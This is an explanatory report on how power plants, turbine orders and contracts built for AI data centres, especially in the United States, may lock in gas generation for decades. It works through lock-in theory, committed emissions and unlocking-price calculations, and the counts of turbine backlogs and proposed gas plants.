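# Energy infrastructure lock-in from the AI buildout and its strategic consequences

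## What lock-in means and what AI is adding to the power system

Energy infrastructure lock-in occurs when past investments in power plants, pipelines and grids, and the rules written around them, make an energy system costly to change. Researchers have studied it since the 1980s and 1990s, mostly to explain why industrial countries kept burning fossil fuels when cleaner options existed. The AI buildout is a new case. AI models train and run in data centres, buildings full of servers, and the largest new ones can draw as much electricity as a city. To supply them, companies and utilities, mostly in the United States, are ordering gas plants, keeping old coal plants open, restarting closed nuclear reactors and planning transmission lines. Most of this equipment lasts for decades, but nobody can forecast AI's electricity needs with much confidence beyond the next few years.

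### Power, energy and the grid

Power is the rate at which energy is produced or used. One gigawatt (GW) of power is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Over the 8,760 hours of a year, a constant 1 GW adds up to 8,760 gigawatt-hours of energy, or 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh). Announcements of new data centres usually give the most power a site could draw, in gigawatts, while national statistics give the energy all sites used over a year, in terawatt-hours.

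A power plant's capacity factor is its actual output as a share of what it would produce if it ran at full power all year. A 1 GW gas plant with a capacity factor of 60% produces about 5.3 TWh a year, and a 1 GW solar farm at 25% produces about 2.2 TWh. The solar farm also produces nothing at night, which is why planners care about firm power, meaning electricity that a supplier can deliver at any hour, whatever the weather. Gas, coal and nuclear plants provide firm power, while wind and solar need batteries or other backup to do so.

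Data centres run day and night, so their owners put a high value on firm power. But the load of AI servers repeatedly swings by more than half of rated capacity within a second, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA), and operators are installing batteries to absorb the swings.

Most customers take their electricity from the grid, the network of lines and substations that pools the output of many plants. A very large new customer often has to wait while the grid operator checks whether the lines can carry the extra load and then reinforces them. Some developers avoid the wait by building power plants at the data centre that feed it directly, which is called on-site or behind-the-meter generation. The IEA thinks 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas plants may power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States, though most operators would still rather connect to the grid.

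### How much electricity data centres use

The world's data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, equivalent to an average load of about 55 GW. In its central projection, the IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) puts their use at about 950 TWh in 2030, an average of 108 GW and around 3% of world electricity demand. Their share in 2025 was about 1.7%, based on the world total of 28,600 TWh in the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*. These totals cover every kind of data centre, including those that handle email and bank records. Consumption at AI-focused sites rose by 50% in 2025, and the IEA expects it to triple between 2025 and 2030.

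Data centres accounted for only about a twelfth of the growth in world electricity demand in 2025. Their demand rose by 17%, or roughly 70 TWh, while total demand rose by 3%, or more than 800 TWh.

The United States looks different because its electricity demand had hardly been growing. The IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* projects that US consumption will rise by close to 2% a year to 2030, more than twice the rate of the past decade, with data centres as a major driver. Because data centres cluster in particular areas, a utility whose sales were roughly flat for a decade may now face requests from a handful of customers for the output of several new power plants.

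The IEA's central projection for 2030 is close to the one it published a year earlier. It now considers much faster growth before 2030 less likely, because developers cannot get enough chips, turbines and grid connections, but it sees more room for demand to exceed its projections after 2030. Energy use per AI task has been falling by at least a factor of ten a year, while newer uses such as video generation and AI agents can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than a simple text answer. Total demand depends on the balance between these two trends, so a small error in estimating either one can change the projection substantially.

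Financing is another source of uncertainty. Five technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and the IEA expects them to spend 75% more in 2026. That is more than the world invests in producing oil and natural gas. The companies can no longer fund data centres on this scale from their own balance sheets, so construction could slow quickly if investors lose confidence.

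### Path dependence and carbon lock-in

Path dependence is the wider pattern in which early choices shape which later choices are available or affordable. Railway companies, for example, nearly always built new lines to the same track width as the lines they met, even when their engineers favoured another, so that trains could run through. Power systems meet all three conditions for path dependence that the economist Paul David gave in the 1980s. *Path Dependence*, an entry on the economic history site EH.Net, lists them: the parts of the system have to fit together, the technique has to become more rewarding as more people use it, and the investments have to be close to irreversible, for instance because the equipment is durable.

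Unruh (2000), in *Understanding carbon lock-in*, applied the idea to fossil fuels. Carbon lock-in, in his account, comes about because technologies and institutions grow up together and reinforce each other. Much of the work is done by increasing returns, the tendency of a technology to improve or get cheaper as its use spreads, and he takes four sources of these from earlier economists:

- Scale: producers spread their fixed costs over more output.
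- Learning: firms and workers get better at what they do repeatedly.
- Expectations: buyers grow more confident in a technology that others already use.
- Networks: each new line, user or supplier makes the rest of the system more useful.

Unruh's own electrical example is the contest of the late 1880s between Thomas Edison's direct current, which could not travel more than about 2 km, and the alternating current that Westinghouse backed. Alternating current won, and with it came large central power stations and long transmission lines, the layout that data centres are now queuing to join. (Inside their walls, AI data centres are moving back towards direct current, at high voltage.)

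He also describes a loop that is still recognisable. Regulators approve new power plants, the larger system delivers cheaper and more reliable electricity, customers find new uses for it, and regulators approve more plants to meet the demand. Regulators also have a personal reason to prefer familiar technology, since they can lose their jobs over a blackout. Unruh calls lock-in persistent but not permanent. Lighting, for example, went from whale oil to gas to electricity.

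*Carbon Lock-In*, a 2016 review by Seto, Davis and colleagues, divides lock-in into three types. Infrastructural lock-in comes from equipment that is expensive, slow to build and long-lived, including pipelines and other equipment that burns no fuel itself but loses its value if others stop burning fuel. Institutional lock-in comes from laws, regulators and markets. According to the review, it is usually deliberate, which matters a good deal for AI. Companies and officials who benefit from an arrangement write rules to protect it, and the resources they gain help them defend those rules later. Behavioural lock-in comes from habits and social norms. The evidence for it is the thinnest and mostly concerns how people travel. It probably matters least for data centres so far, though that could change if AI tools become a daily routine for a billion people.

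Lock-in can be harmful or beneficial. Seto and colleagues reserve "carbon lock-in" for the harmful kind, but they also give examples of the beneficial kind. France responded to the oil shocks of the 1970s by building reactors, and nuclear power rose from 25% of its electricity in 1980 to 75% in 2012. Neither domestic protest nor the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima seem to have changed that policy. In Germany, early support for renewables created an industry whose lobbyists later helped defeat an attempt by the older power companies to repeal the policy. A reactor restart or a transmission line paid for by AI companies could lock in low-carbon power in much the same way.

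Gas is harder to classify because the answer depends on the comparison. The World Resources Institute essay *Breaking Carbon Lock-In through Innovation and Decline* uses the example of Ontario, which has built and contracted more than 9,000 megawatts of gas plants since 2006, about a third of its capacity, with much of it expected to last 30 years. The plants look like progress compared with the coal they replaced, which emitted more, but like a delay compared with what Ontario could have built by the 2030s. The essay treats them as carbon lock-in because they brought with them owners, trained staff and market rules that favour more gas and slow the move to renewables and storage.

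Researchers commonly describe energy transitions on several levels. New technologies start in niches, where they can improve before they have to compete on price. Solar cells, for example, had space flight and off-grid sites, and later subsidised markets. Around the niches is the established regime of utilities, plants, rules and customers' habits. Outside pressures, such as oil embargoes and nuclear accidents, act on the whole system, and a transition tends to happen when one of them unsettles the regime while a niche technology is ready to expand. Unruh (2002) argued that industrial countries may need such outside pressure to escape carbon lock-in at all. AI is an unusual outside pressure because it increases demand for both established and niche technologies. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, which strengthens the regime, and in recent months one data centre operator signed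 up for the largest battery project ever by energy capacity, four times the previous record.

### Lock-in and stranding

Lock-in means that a plant keeps running when it should close. Stranding is nearly the opposite. An asset is stranded when it stops earning its expected return before its owner has recovered the cost, which can happen because fuel becomes too expensive, power becomes too cheap, or a government orders the plant shut. Seto and colleagues distinguish between closing a plant early in its life, when the owner loses unrecovered capital, and closing it later, when the owner loses only expected profits. The second loss is much easier for a government to impose.

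Auth, Kincer and Thurber (2022) point out in *Untangling 'Stranded Assets' and 'Carbon Lock-In'* that the same plant usually doesn't pose both risks. They were writing about gas plants in poorer countries, but the reasoning applies generally. A plant locks a country in because it is profitable to run, and a profitable plant is not stranded. The exception is a loss-making plant that the government subsidises, either because its electricity can't be replaced quickly or because closing it would be politically painful. The public then covers the losses while the plant keeps emitting.

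Auth and colleagues conclude that the strategies against lock-in and stranding are very similar. This seems right for engineering choices. A simple-cycle plant, which burns gas in a turbine without recovering the waste heat, does reasonably well on both counts because it is cheap to build, pays for itself fairly soon and can later serve as backup for wind and solar. Financial measures, however, can reduce one risk while increasing the other. Against stranding, they suggest public guarantees and insurance for investors. A guarantee makes a gas plant easier to finance, and it can leave the government with a bill if it later wants the plant closed. A strict carbon price makes the plant less likely to run for too long but more likely to ruin its owner. A 20-year power purchase agreement, in which a customer commits to buy a plant's electricity on set terms, removes most of the owner's risk but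 also gives the owner a good reason to keep the plant available for 20 years.

### Does persistence prove a mistake?

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), the economists Liebowitz and Margolis argue that claims of lock-in usually prove much less than they appear to. They distinguish three degrees of path dependence. In the first, an early choice has lasting effects but nothing has gone wrong. For example, a firm may be "locked in" to an old machine only because running it costs less than buying and running a new one. In the second, the choice turns out badly for reasons nobody could have known at the time. Only the third involves an error that could have been remedied, because people passed up a better option that was known and attainable when they chose.

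Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that the third kind is common, because someone who knew that another technology would be better could profit from getting people to adopt it. They respond to an example by the economist Brian Arthur, in which the first adopter gets a payoff of 10 from technology A and 4 from technology B. He picks A, and so does everyone after him, although B would give higher payoffs if enough people used it. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that if 100 users were likely in the end, the owner of B could profitably spend up to 2,090 on inducements for early users and the owner of A only 1,450, so B should win. In their account, VHS beat Betamax because customers preferred its longer recording time.

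This argument is weakest for carbon dioxide. The people who gain from lower emissions live all over the world, and many are not yet born, so no entrepreneur can collect money from them to buy out a gas plant. Unruh noted that the industries that stand to lose are few and well organised by comparison. Utilities are also regulated, and a rival with a better idea often cannot enter the market and outbid them. A narrower version of the argument survives, however, because Liebowitz and Margolis ask for a feasible alternative with all its costs counted, including the cost of arranging it, and a carbon tax that no legislature would pass might not qualify.

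Whether choosing a gas plant in 2026 was a mistake is better judged by the evidence from that time than by whether the plant is still running in 2050. That evidence includes whether the utility had a cheaper bid, for storage or for a data centre willing to cut its use at peak hours, whether that bid still won once planners counted emissions, delay and the cost of switching, and what stopped anyone from taking it. If the plants end up idle because AI demand fell short, their builders will probably claim that this was a second-degree case, in which nobody could have known. That defence will be weaker than usual because the IEA wrote in 2026 that some of the data centres in project pipelines will never go ahead, and that developers often ask for larger grid connections than they need at first.

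### Servers last years and power plants last decades

Seto and colleagues use computers as an example of equipment that owners replace well before it becomes obsolete or uncompetitive. Power plants last much longer. Much of Ontario's gas fleet is expected to last 30 years, and a coal plant can last more than 50. If a company replaces its AI servers every five years, a 30-year gas plant built for the first set will still be there for the next five sets.

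Each new set of servers may need different wiring and cooling. The power density of AI servers rose 11-fold between 2020 and 2025, and the IEA expects it to rise another fourfold by 2027, when a single rack the size of a large refrigerator could have the peak demand of 65 households. A hall designed for the servers of 2020 cannot take such racks without being refitted. Utilities also have to commit to plants and lines before they know how much power a data center will actually use, because operators fill their buildings with servers gradually.

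The plants will not necessarily become stranded assets. A site with a good grid connection is valuable, and as long as AI is profitable, its owner has good reason to replace the servers' chips every few years. In that case the demand for electricity would remain.

If the owner leaves, the plant's future depends largely on who else can use it. Seto and colleagues borrow the term asset specificity for equipment that suits one purpose and cannot easily serve another. A gas plant on the grid is not very specific because it can sell to homes and factories. The more likely problem is that it keeps running for decades for customers who never asked for it. An on-site plant with no grid link has only one buyer, so the greater risk is stranding. In both cases, the decision to build comes long before future demand is clear. A gas plant that opens in 2030 with a 30-year life would run until 2060, 25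 years past the end of the IEA's projections for data centres.

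## Why a gas plant keeps running once it is built

Suppose a utility opens a 1 GW combined-cycle gas plant in 2030 to serve new data centres. A combined-cycle plant burns gas in one turbine and uses the hot exhaust to make steam for another, so it gets about 50% more electricity from the same fuel than a simple-cycle plant does. Before construction, the utility compares the plant's full cost with that of the alternatives. Once the plant opens, the utility can't get back what it spent on construction, so it compares only the cost of running the plant with the full cost of building something new. Much of the carbon lock-in in gas power comes from this change in the comparison.

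### One plant from investment to replacement

Seto and colleagues plot the plant's value to its owner over time. The value falls during construction, starts to rise once earnings exceed costs, and passes zero when the owner has recovered the investment. A period of profit follows, until repairs to the ageing plant start to cut into its earnings. Financing and permitting a replacement takes years, so the owner has to choose one well before the old plant wears out, based on guesses about future costs and policies. An owner who waits too long will probably keep repairing the old plant at rising expense.

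Lazard's *Levelized Cost of Energy+* (2026), an investment bank's yearly comparison of power costs, puts the cost of building a combined-cycle plant in the United States at $1,450 to $2,100 per kilowatt. Recent quotes for plants opening after 2028 are $2,400 to $2,600, partly because turbines are scarce. If the 1 GW plant costs $2 billion, level payments over 30 years at Lazard's average financing cost of 7.7% a year come to about $173 million a year, ignoring taxes. At a 60% capacity factor, that is $33 per megawatt-hour (MWh) produced.

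At a gas price of $3.80 per million British thermal units (MMBtu), the plant spends about $26 on fuel and $3 on upkeep for each MWh. Running it is therefore worthwhile at $29 per MWh, although the owner needs $62 to cover all its costs.

Now suppose the price of electricity settles at $45. The plant is a bad investment, because it earns $89 million a year less than its investors need. But it still brings in $16 per MWh more than it costs to run, or about $84 million a year, and the owner would lose that by closing it. Bankruptcy changes little, since anyone who buys the plant cheaply faces the same $29 and the same market price. (Real prices move from hour to hour, so a plant runs when the price is above its running cost and stands idle otherwise.)

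Closing early also leaves a large debt, because level payments go mostly to interest at first. After 20 years, about $1.2 billion of the $2 billion would still be unpaid. RMI's *You Might Be Paying for a Worthless Gas Plant*, an essay from an American clean energy non-profit, compares this to taking out a 30-year mortgage on a house that the local government will demolish in 20. RMI wants regulators to match the repayment period to a plant's likely useful life. For this plant, a 20-year schedule would raise the yearly payment by about 15%, to $199 million. The change would help most before construction, when a higher price for gas power could still affect the decision to build.

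### Committed emissions

Researchers use committed emissions to put a number on what a new plant implies for the climate. The formula is

committed emissions = capacity × 8,760 hours × capacity factor × emissions per MWh × lifetime

A modern combined-cycle plant burns about 6.8 MMBtu of gas per MWh, and each MMBtu releases about 0.053 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the plant emits about 0.36 tonnes per MWh. At 60% of capacity, the 1 GW plant generates 5.3 million MWh and emits 1.9 million tonnes (Mt) of carbon dioxide a year, or 57 Mt over 30 years. The 60% is realistic, since US gas plants averaged 58.4% in 2025, according to North American Clean Energy, a trade magazine quoting government data.

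Lifetime and capacity factor matter equally in the formula, as these totals for the same plant show.

| Capacity factor | 20 years | 30 years | 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 19 Mt | 28 Mt | 38 Mt |
| 60% | 38 Mt | 57 Mt | 76 Mt |
| 80% | 50 Mt | 76 Mt | 101 Mt |

A plant that serves data centres around the clock could well end up in the bottom row.

Published estimates fall on both sides of 57 Mt. Seto and colleagues report a rule of thumb that every 12 GW of new gas capacity commits the world to 1 Gt of carbon dioxide, or 83 Mt per GW. A 40-year life would bring the example plant to 76 Mt, and less efficient plants could account for the rest. Global Energy Monitor, a research group that tracks fossil fuel projects, counts almost 252 GW of gas plants in development in the United States. A news report on its figures, e-mc2.gr's *US leads record global surge in gas-fired power driven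 by AI demands*, gives their lifetime emissions as 12.1 Gt, or 48 Mt per GW. This estimate may be lower partly because some of the plants are simple-cycle units, which usually run far fewer hours.

The assumed lifetime matters even more for plants that already exist. Seto and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's power plants would emit another 98 Gt if each lasted 20 years, 307 Gt if each lasted 40, and 578 Gt if each lasted 60. Cutting the lifetime from 40 years to 20 removes more than two-thirds of the emissions because plants already more than 20 years old would emit nothing more.

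The formula also assumes that a plant runs equally hard all its life. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), a separate body from the IEA, found in *Use of natural gas-fired generation differs in the United States by technology* (2024) that combined-cycle plants that opened from 2014 onwards had an average capacity factor of 66% in 2022. Those from 1999 to 2013 averaged 57%, and older ones 36%. A plant that followed this pattern over 30 years would emit about 52 Mt instead of 57. But the figures compare different plants in a single year, and the old ones were less efficient from the start, so a plant that opens in 2030 need not decline in the same way.

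### Erickson's four measures

Committed emissions don't show whether a plant is one too many, since even an ambitious climate plan might include some gas. Erickson et al. (2015), in *Assessing carbon lock-in*, tried to separate the excess, and they proposed four measures of how strongly a technology locks in carbon:

- Lifetime: how many years the equipment normally runs.
- Over-committed emissions: the lifetime emissions of equipment that people would build on the current path but not on a low-carbon one.
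- Unlocking price: the carbon price at which replacing working equipment with a low-carbon alternative becomes cheaper than running it.
- Institutional strength: the technology's market share on the current path divided by its share on the low-carbon path, as a rough stand-in for the political and commercial support that comes with size.

If a country builds two identical coal plants a year when its low-carbon plan allows for one, it commits each year to one plant's lifetime emissions more than planned. Erickson et al. calculated this excess for equipment installed worldwide between 2015 and 2030. They used two IEA scenarios, one consistent with 2°C of warming and one with about 6°C, which was where the IEA then said the world was heading. Few analysts would use the 6°C path as a baseline today, so the totals are mainly of historical interest.

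Coal plants accounted for 200 Gt of the 270 Gt of over-committed emissions, and retiring them early would have taken a carbon price of about $30 per tonne. Gas plants came second with 25 Gt and would have needed a price of about $20. Petrol and diesel cars came third with 14 Gt, but would have needed a price above $1,000.

On these numbers, gas lock-in looks fairly easy to undo. But Erickson et al. warned that their gas results were among their most uncertain, because the economics of a gas plant depend heavily on the price of gas and researchers disagree about how much gas a low-carbon system needs. If a plan would keep the 1 GW plant as backup, little or none of the 57 Mt is excess, but if the plan has no room for the plant, all of it is.

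### The unlocking price

The unlocking price follows from the comparison that the owner faces after construction:

unlocking price = (replacement's full cost per MWh − old plant's running cost per MWh) ÷ tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh

Suppose the replacement costs $80 per MWh over its life, including construction, finance and upkeep. The gas plant costs $29 per MWh to run and emits 0.36 tonnes per MWh. Dividing the $51 gap by 0.36 gives an unlocking price of about $142 per tonne. If the price of gas doubles to $7.60 per MMBtu, the running cost rises to $55, the gap shrinks to $25, and the unlocking price falls to about $69.

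Each increase of $1 per million Btu in the price of gas lowers the unlocking price by about $19 per tonne, however efficient the plant is, because fuel use and emissions rise together. EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) forecasts that the main US benchmark price will fall from an average of $3.37 in 2026 to $2.88 in 2027, which alone would raise the unlocking price for American gas plants by about $9 per tonne. In Europe, where the war between the United States and Iran has disrupted supplies, the benchmark averaged $28.51 in October. If that price lasted, the plant's fuel would cost about $194 per MWh, and almost any replacement would be cheaper even without a carbon price. But owners plan decades ahead, and the European price was $11.27 as recently as February.

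Contracts can have the opposite effect. *Lock-in all over the world*, a briefing by the consultancy Frontier Economics on how to test gas investments for lock-in, lists take-or-pay contracts among the causes. The buyer under such a contract pays for gas whether or not it burns any, so closing the plant doesn't save the cost of fuel. In the example, an owner who could not resell the gas would save only the $3 of upkeep by closing, and the unlocking price would rise from $142 to about $214.

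Lazard estimates that existing American combined-cycle plants cost $32 to $51 per MWh to run, averaging $42. That is more than the $29 in the example, partly because the existing plants are less efficient. At their typical fuel use, they emit about 0.39 tonnes of CO2 per MWh. The table below compares them with several replacements. Some of the costs come from EIA's *Levelized Costs of New Generation Resources in the Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026), which covers plants entering service in 2031 and includes tax credits where they apply.

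| Replacement | Full cost per MWh | Unlocking price per tonne |
|---|---|---|
| Onshore wind alone (Lazard average) | $68 | $67 |
| Onshore wind with battery (Lazard average) | $95 | $136 |
| Solar with battery (EIA) | $94 | $133 |
| Solar with battery (Lazard average) | $109 | $172 |
| New nuclear (EIA) | $88 | $118 |
| New nuclear (Lazard average) | $215 | $444 |

The two nuclear figures differ so much mainly because Lazard starts from the actual cost of the most recent American reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, while the EIA models a future plant and subtracts a tax credit. The averages also cover a wide range. Lazard's cheapest wind farm with a battery, at $49, already undercuts its most expensive existing gas plant, at $51, so the wind farm would need no carbon price to compete with that plant.

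All of these are far above the $20 per tonne that Erickson et al. found. At 0.36 tonnes per MWh, a price of $20 means new low-carbon power would cost only about $7 per MWh more than running an existing gas plant. They assumed that substitutes would keep getting cheaper until about halfway through the old plant's life, and for some years that looked right. Lazard's average for new onshore wind fell from $55 per MWh in 2015 to $38 in 2021, but it has since risen to $68. The Erickson et al. estimate was also global, and many countries pay much more for gas than the United States does.

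These unlocking prices are probably too low for data centres, because they compare the average cost of a MWh without regard to when the electricity arrives. Lazard pairs 100 MW of wind turbines with a battery that can deliver 50 MW for four hours, which would not carry a data centre through a calm week. Lazard separately estimates the cost of covering such gaps with other plants. In PJM, the grid region that includes northern Virginia's data centres, adding this cost brings wind with a battery to $127 per MWh and the unlocking price to about $218. The EIA calls direct comparisons of levelized cost, the full cost per MWh used here, misleading as a test of competitiveness. Its model adds a good deal of wind and hardly any solar in 2031, although the two cost about the same on average, because wind is worth more to the grid in certain regions.

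### Keeping the plant as backup

Owners can keep running a gas plant as before or close it. Erickson et al. noted that undoing lock-in for gas may instead mean switching from steady operation to occasional use, when demand peaks or other sources fall short.

The table points to a possible reason. Wind without a battery has about half the unlocking price of wind with one, so displacing gas when the wind blows is much cheaper than replacing it at every hour. Keeping the idle plant is also cheap. By Lazard's figures for fixed upkeep, holding a 1 GW combined-cycle plant ready costs $18 million to $33 million a year before fuel. Lazard puts the cost of building the same capacity new in PJM, minus earnings from electricity sales, at $5.50 per kilowatt per month, or $66 million a year for 1 GW. A grid that needs firm power for a few hundred hours a year will usually do better to pay to keep the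 old plant open.

Switching a plant to backup can cut its emissions substantially. Suppose the example plant runs at 60% of capacity for 15 years and then at 13%, the average for simple-cycle plants in 2022, for another 15. It would emit about 35 Mt in total, compared with 57 Mt if it stayed at 60% for all 30 years and 28 Mt if it closed after 15. Switching to backup would therefore avoid nearly four-fifths of the emissions that closing would. In practice the share would be a little lower, because frequent starts and stops raise fuel use per MWh.

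Something like this is happening in California. Between April 2024 and April 2026, solar capacity on the state's main grid rose by 19% and battery capacity by 79%, while gas capacity stayed almost unchanged at 29 GW, according to CleanTechnica's *Solar Generation in CAISO Surpassed Natural Gas in the First 5 Months* (2026). Solar farms generated more electricity than gas plants in the first five months of 2026, though spring favours solar. Electricity imports also reduced the need for gas power. Utility Dive, a trade publication, reports that they doubled, partly because a drought that had cut hydroelectric output in the Pacific Northwest had ended. A dry year could shift some of that demand back to the gas plants.

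Owners elsewhere are also keeping their gas plants. EIA (2026) lists only 4.6 GW of gas capacity for retirement in 2026, almost 1% of the American fleet. Three-quarters of the retiring capacity is in old steam units rather than combined-cycle plants.

The main objection to counting on backup use is that an owner can reverse it. According to EIA data, many American combined-cycle plants ran at less than 30% of capacity in 2005, but by 2015 many ran at 50% to 80%. The fleet's average rose from 40% in 2008 to 57% in 2022, which EIA analysts attribute to more efficient new plants and the price of gas. Lazard says owners are also already running existing plants more often as electricity use rises, which spreads fixed costs over more output. A gas plant that spends the 2040s as backup could therefore return to full use if a large data centre opened nearby.

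A legal limit on running hours would be harder to reverse than a change in prices. A rule that the US Environmental Protection Agency issued in April 2024 required new gas turbines to capture 90% of their carbon dioxide by 2032 if they ran above a 40% capacity factor. At exactly 40%, the example plant would emit about 38 Mt over 30 years. The EIA estimates that a new combined-cycle plant without carbon capture costs $77 per MWh with the rule in force and $56 with it repealed. The cost is higher under the rule because the owner has to recover the same construction cost from fewer hours. New onshore wind costs $57 in the EIA's figures, so the rule makes gas clearly more expensive than wind before a utility builds either, when it can still choose between them without stranding a plant.

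## Turbine orders and gas plants built at data centres

Developers of AI data centres have proposed far more gas capacity than anyone expects them to build. Cancelling a planned plant costs almost nothing at first but a great deal late in the process, so the amount of carbon lock-in depends on how many projects continue past the point where cancelling is cheap.

### From a site to a plant

Developers need land before they can build, and many proposals lack it. By mid-2024, would-be customers had asked the utility AEP Ohio to connect 35 GW of new load, and 68% of that came from developers without control of a site, according to *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025). Those requests were for grid power, but a developer can just as easily announce a gas plant without controlling a site.

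Turbine makers have sold their output years ahead, so developers pay to reserve a production slot. Pandey and colleagues describe the later slots as non-refundable, which makes this deposit the first money a developer can't get back. A company that can afford a data centre could absorb the loss.

A firm order commits the buyer to a particular machine, and buyers normally pay in instalments as the maker builds it. Siemens Energy, the German manufacturer, tries to turn reservations into firm orders within 6 to 12 months on average, according to S&P Global's *Siemens Energy lifts global gas turbine outlook on data center demand* (2026). Cancelling a firm order costs much more than cancelling a reservation, but while the wait for new turbines is years long, a developer whose data centre falls through can probably sell the turbine for most of what it paid. Reselling would be much harder in a slump,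 because many owners would be selling at once.

The plant also needs an air permit, which can take a year or more even in Texas, one of the quicker states. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, chose a site on the Tennessee-Mississippi border to improve its chances of getting a permit, and Mississippi approved a gigawatt-scale plant when Tennessee could not do so in time. Permits often name the turbine models, so Cleanview, a market intelligence company, combines the permits with satellite images to work out which projects are real.

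Gas Processing News' *GE Vernova expects 80 GW of gas turbine contracts by year's end* (2025) lists the supply of pipelines among the biggest obstacles to new plants, along with state and local permits. Pipeline companies usually won't build a line until customers sign long contracts to pay for capacity whether or not they use it. A developer can try to resell unused capacity, but a line to a remote campus is of little use to anyone else.

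Most of the remaining money becomes unrecoverable during construction, since foundations, piping and wages have no resale value. A large turbine plant takes 24 to 30 months to build, install and test. It probably passes the point of no return early in that period, once the pipeline contract is in force and crews have poured the concrete, though a rented turbine on a truck trailer may never reach that point.

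### The order books

Three companies make most of the world's large gas turbines, and all of them have long queues.

| Maker | On the books in mid-2026 | Current output per year | Planned output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | 116 GW (53 GW firm, 63 GW reserved) | about 20 GW | 24 GW in 2028, 30 GW in 2030 |
| Siemens Energy | 69 GW of firm orders | 15 to 16 GW | more than 30 GW by 2028–2030 |
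| Mitsubishi | 35 GW (large turbines only) | – | about 30% more |

The totals in the second column don't measure the same thing. Siemens Energy's 69 GW is its backlog of orders, according to Utility Dive. The company expected orders and reservations together to reach 90 to 100 GW by the end of its financial year in September. Mitsubishi's 35 GW, which Jaffe (2026) reports for the energy training company EUCI, leaves out its smaller machines.

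GE Vernova's gas turbine backlog was 100 GW in March. Over the next three months, the company converted 10 GW of reservations into firm orders and shipped only 3 GW, according to Turbomachinery Magazine's *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (2026). Martucci's *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (2026) reports that it was already taking reservations for delivery in 2031. After the third quarter, the company raised its forecast of the backlog at the end of 2026 to at least 130 GW, compared with about 47 GW at the start of 2025. It also expects its average price per kilowatt to be almost 50% higher in 2026 than in 2025, according to the Russian trade report *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (ServerNews, 2026).

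Only about a fifth of GE Vernova's gas customers are data centre operators. The IEA found a similarly small direct share across the whole market. Buyers outside the United States placed nearly 60% of turbine orders in 2025, and most of those orders were largely unrelated to data centres. American buyers ordered about 54 GW, of which the IEA could trace only around 10% to plants that would power data centres directly. Another 24 GW went to states where data centre load is large or growing fast. Much of AI's effect on turbine orders therefore probably comes through utilities, which order turbines for the grid.

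### What the makers stand to lose

Turbine makers have been through a similar boom before. Between 1997 and 2002, deregulation and forecasts of electricity demand from the internet set off a rush for turbines, and GE shipped more than 60 GW in 2001. Orders then collapsed. A second slump, from 2017 to 2022, took both GE and Siemens below 10 GW a year. The first bust did little to undo the lock-in from plants already sold, since many that were idle most of the time in 2005 were heavily used ten years later.

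Turbine makers have expanded cautiously this time. GE Vernova has put about 325 new machines into its existing factories and expects to reach 400 by the end of the year, but it isn't planning new buildings for most of the increase. Non-refundable reservations also move some of the risk to buyers. The foundries that cast turbine blades may be more cautious still. Four companies dominate Western production. They are much smaller than their customers, so they would suffer most if they expanded for a boom that ended.

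Even so, every expansion gives a maker a stake in continued demand. At 30 GW a year, GE Vernova would work through 130 GW in little more than four years. To keep its factories busy after that, it would need new orders at about one and a half times the 20 GW a year it averaged between 2006 and 2016. If American data centres stopped ordering, the obvious way to replace those orders would be to cut prices for other buyers. Siemens Energy's chief executive, Christian Bruch, says many other buyers put off decisions because data centres and the United States were taking so much capacity, and that demand in Asia and the Middle East is now coming back. So a collapse in AI demand could make gas plants cheaper elsewhere. Makers also earn money from servicing turbines for decades after the sale, which gives them an interest in plants staying open.

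It isn't clear how much of this depends on AI. Siemens Energy puts the market without data centres at 70 to 80 GW a year, while the IEA estimates that the leading producers can now make only 50 to 60 GW a year. If Siemens Energy is right, turbine makers would have buyers for most of the new capacity even without data centres. But the forecast comes from a company that sells turbines, and turbine makers badly misjudged demand around 2001.

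### 378 GW on paper

Global Energy Monitor tracked 378 GW of gas capacity in development in the United States in mid-2026, up from 252 GW at the end of 2025. Half of it, 189 GW, would power data centres directly (Martos 2026, *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double*). Martos estimates that the whole buildout would cost $647 billion. If developers completed all of it, the American gas fleet would grow by two-thirds.

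Axios' *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming — maybe* reports that construction had started on 52 GW of the US gas capacity in development, while the other 86% was still at the announced or pre-construction stage. Worldwide, two-thirds of the gas capacity in development has no named turbine or engine maker. Martos said in Global Energy Monitor's press release that it was "nearly impossible nowadays to guess what is a pie in the sky proposal".

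Cleanview's *How Many Gas Power Plants Is America Going To Build?* found that 31% of the American gas plants proposed between 2000 and 2023 reached operation. The rate was lower where utilities have monopolies, at 28% in the Southeast and 18% in the West. At a 30% rate, about 113 GW of today's pipeline would be built. Michael Thomas, Cleanview's founder, expects 20% to 25% (76 to 95 GW) this time because so many projects depend on uncertain data centres.

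At the same completion rates, the 189 GW for data centres would yield 38 to 57 GW, well above the 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas that the IEA projects worldwide for 2030. Part of the gap is timing, because the completion rates have no deadline and would count a plant that opens in 2034. Equipment supply also limits construction, because if American buyers keep getting about 40% of the leading makers' output, they will receive only 20 to 24 GW a year, and utilities want most of it.

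The IEA was also working from older data. It counted about 5.6 GW of on-site gas plants under construction and roughly 90 GW at earlier stages. By mid-2026 Global Energy Monitor had counted 16.9 GW of data centre plants under construction, as Jaffe (2026) reports in another EUCI article. Adding the roughly 2 GW that Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* counts as already built brings the total to about 19 GW. The bottom of the IEA's range now looks too low, and the top is plausible but no longer looks like an upper limit, especially as more developers are choosing engines, which are quicker to install and avoid the wait for turbines.

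Satellite images suggest some caution about the label "under construction". The IEA tracked 63 on-site plants with a combined capacity of 50 GW. In February 2026, 75% of that capacity was still at the pre-construction stage, 10% was at sites under preparation, 11% had visible structures, and only about 5% was complete, the same share as a year earlier.

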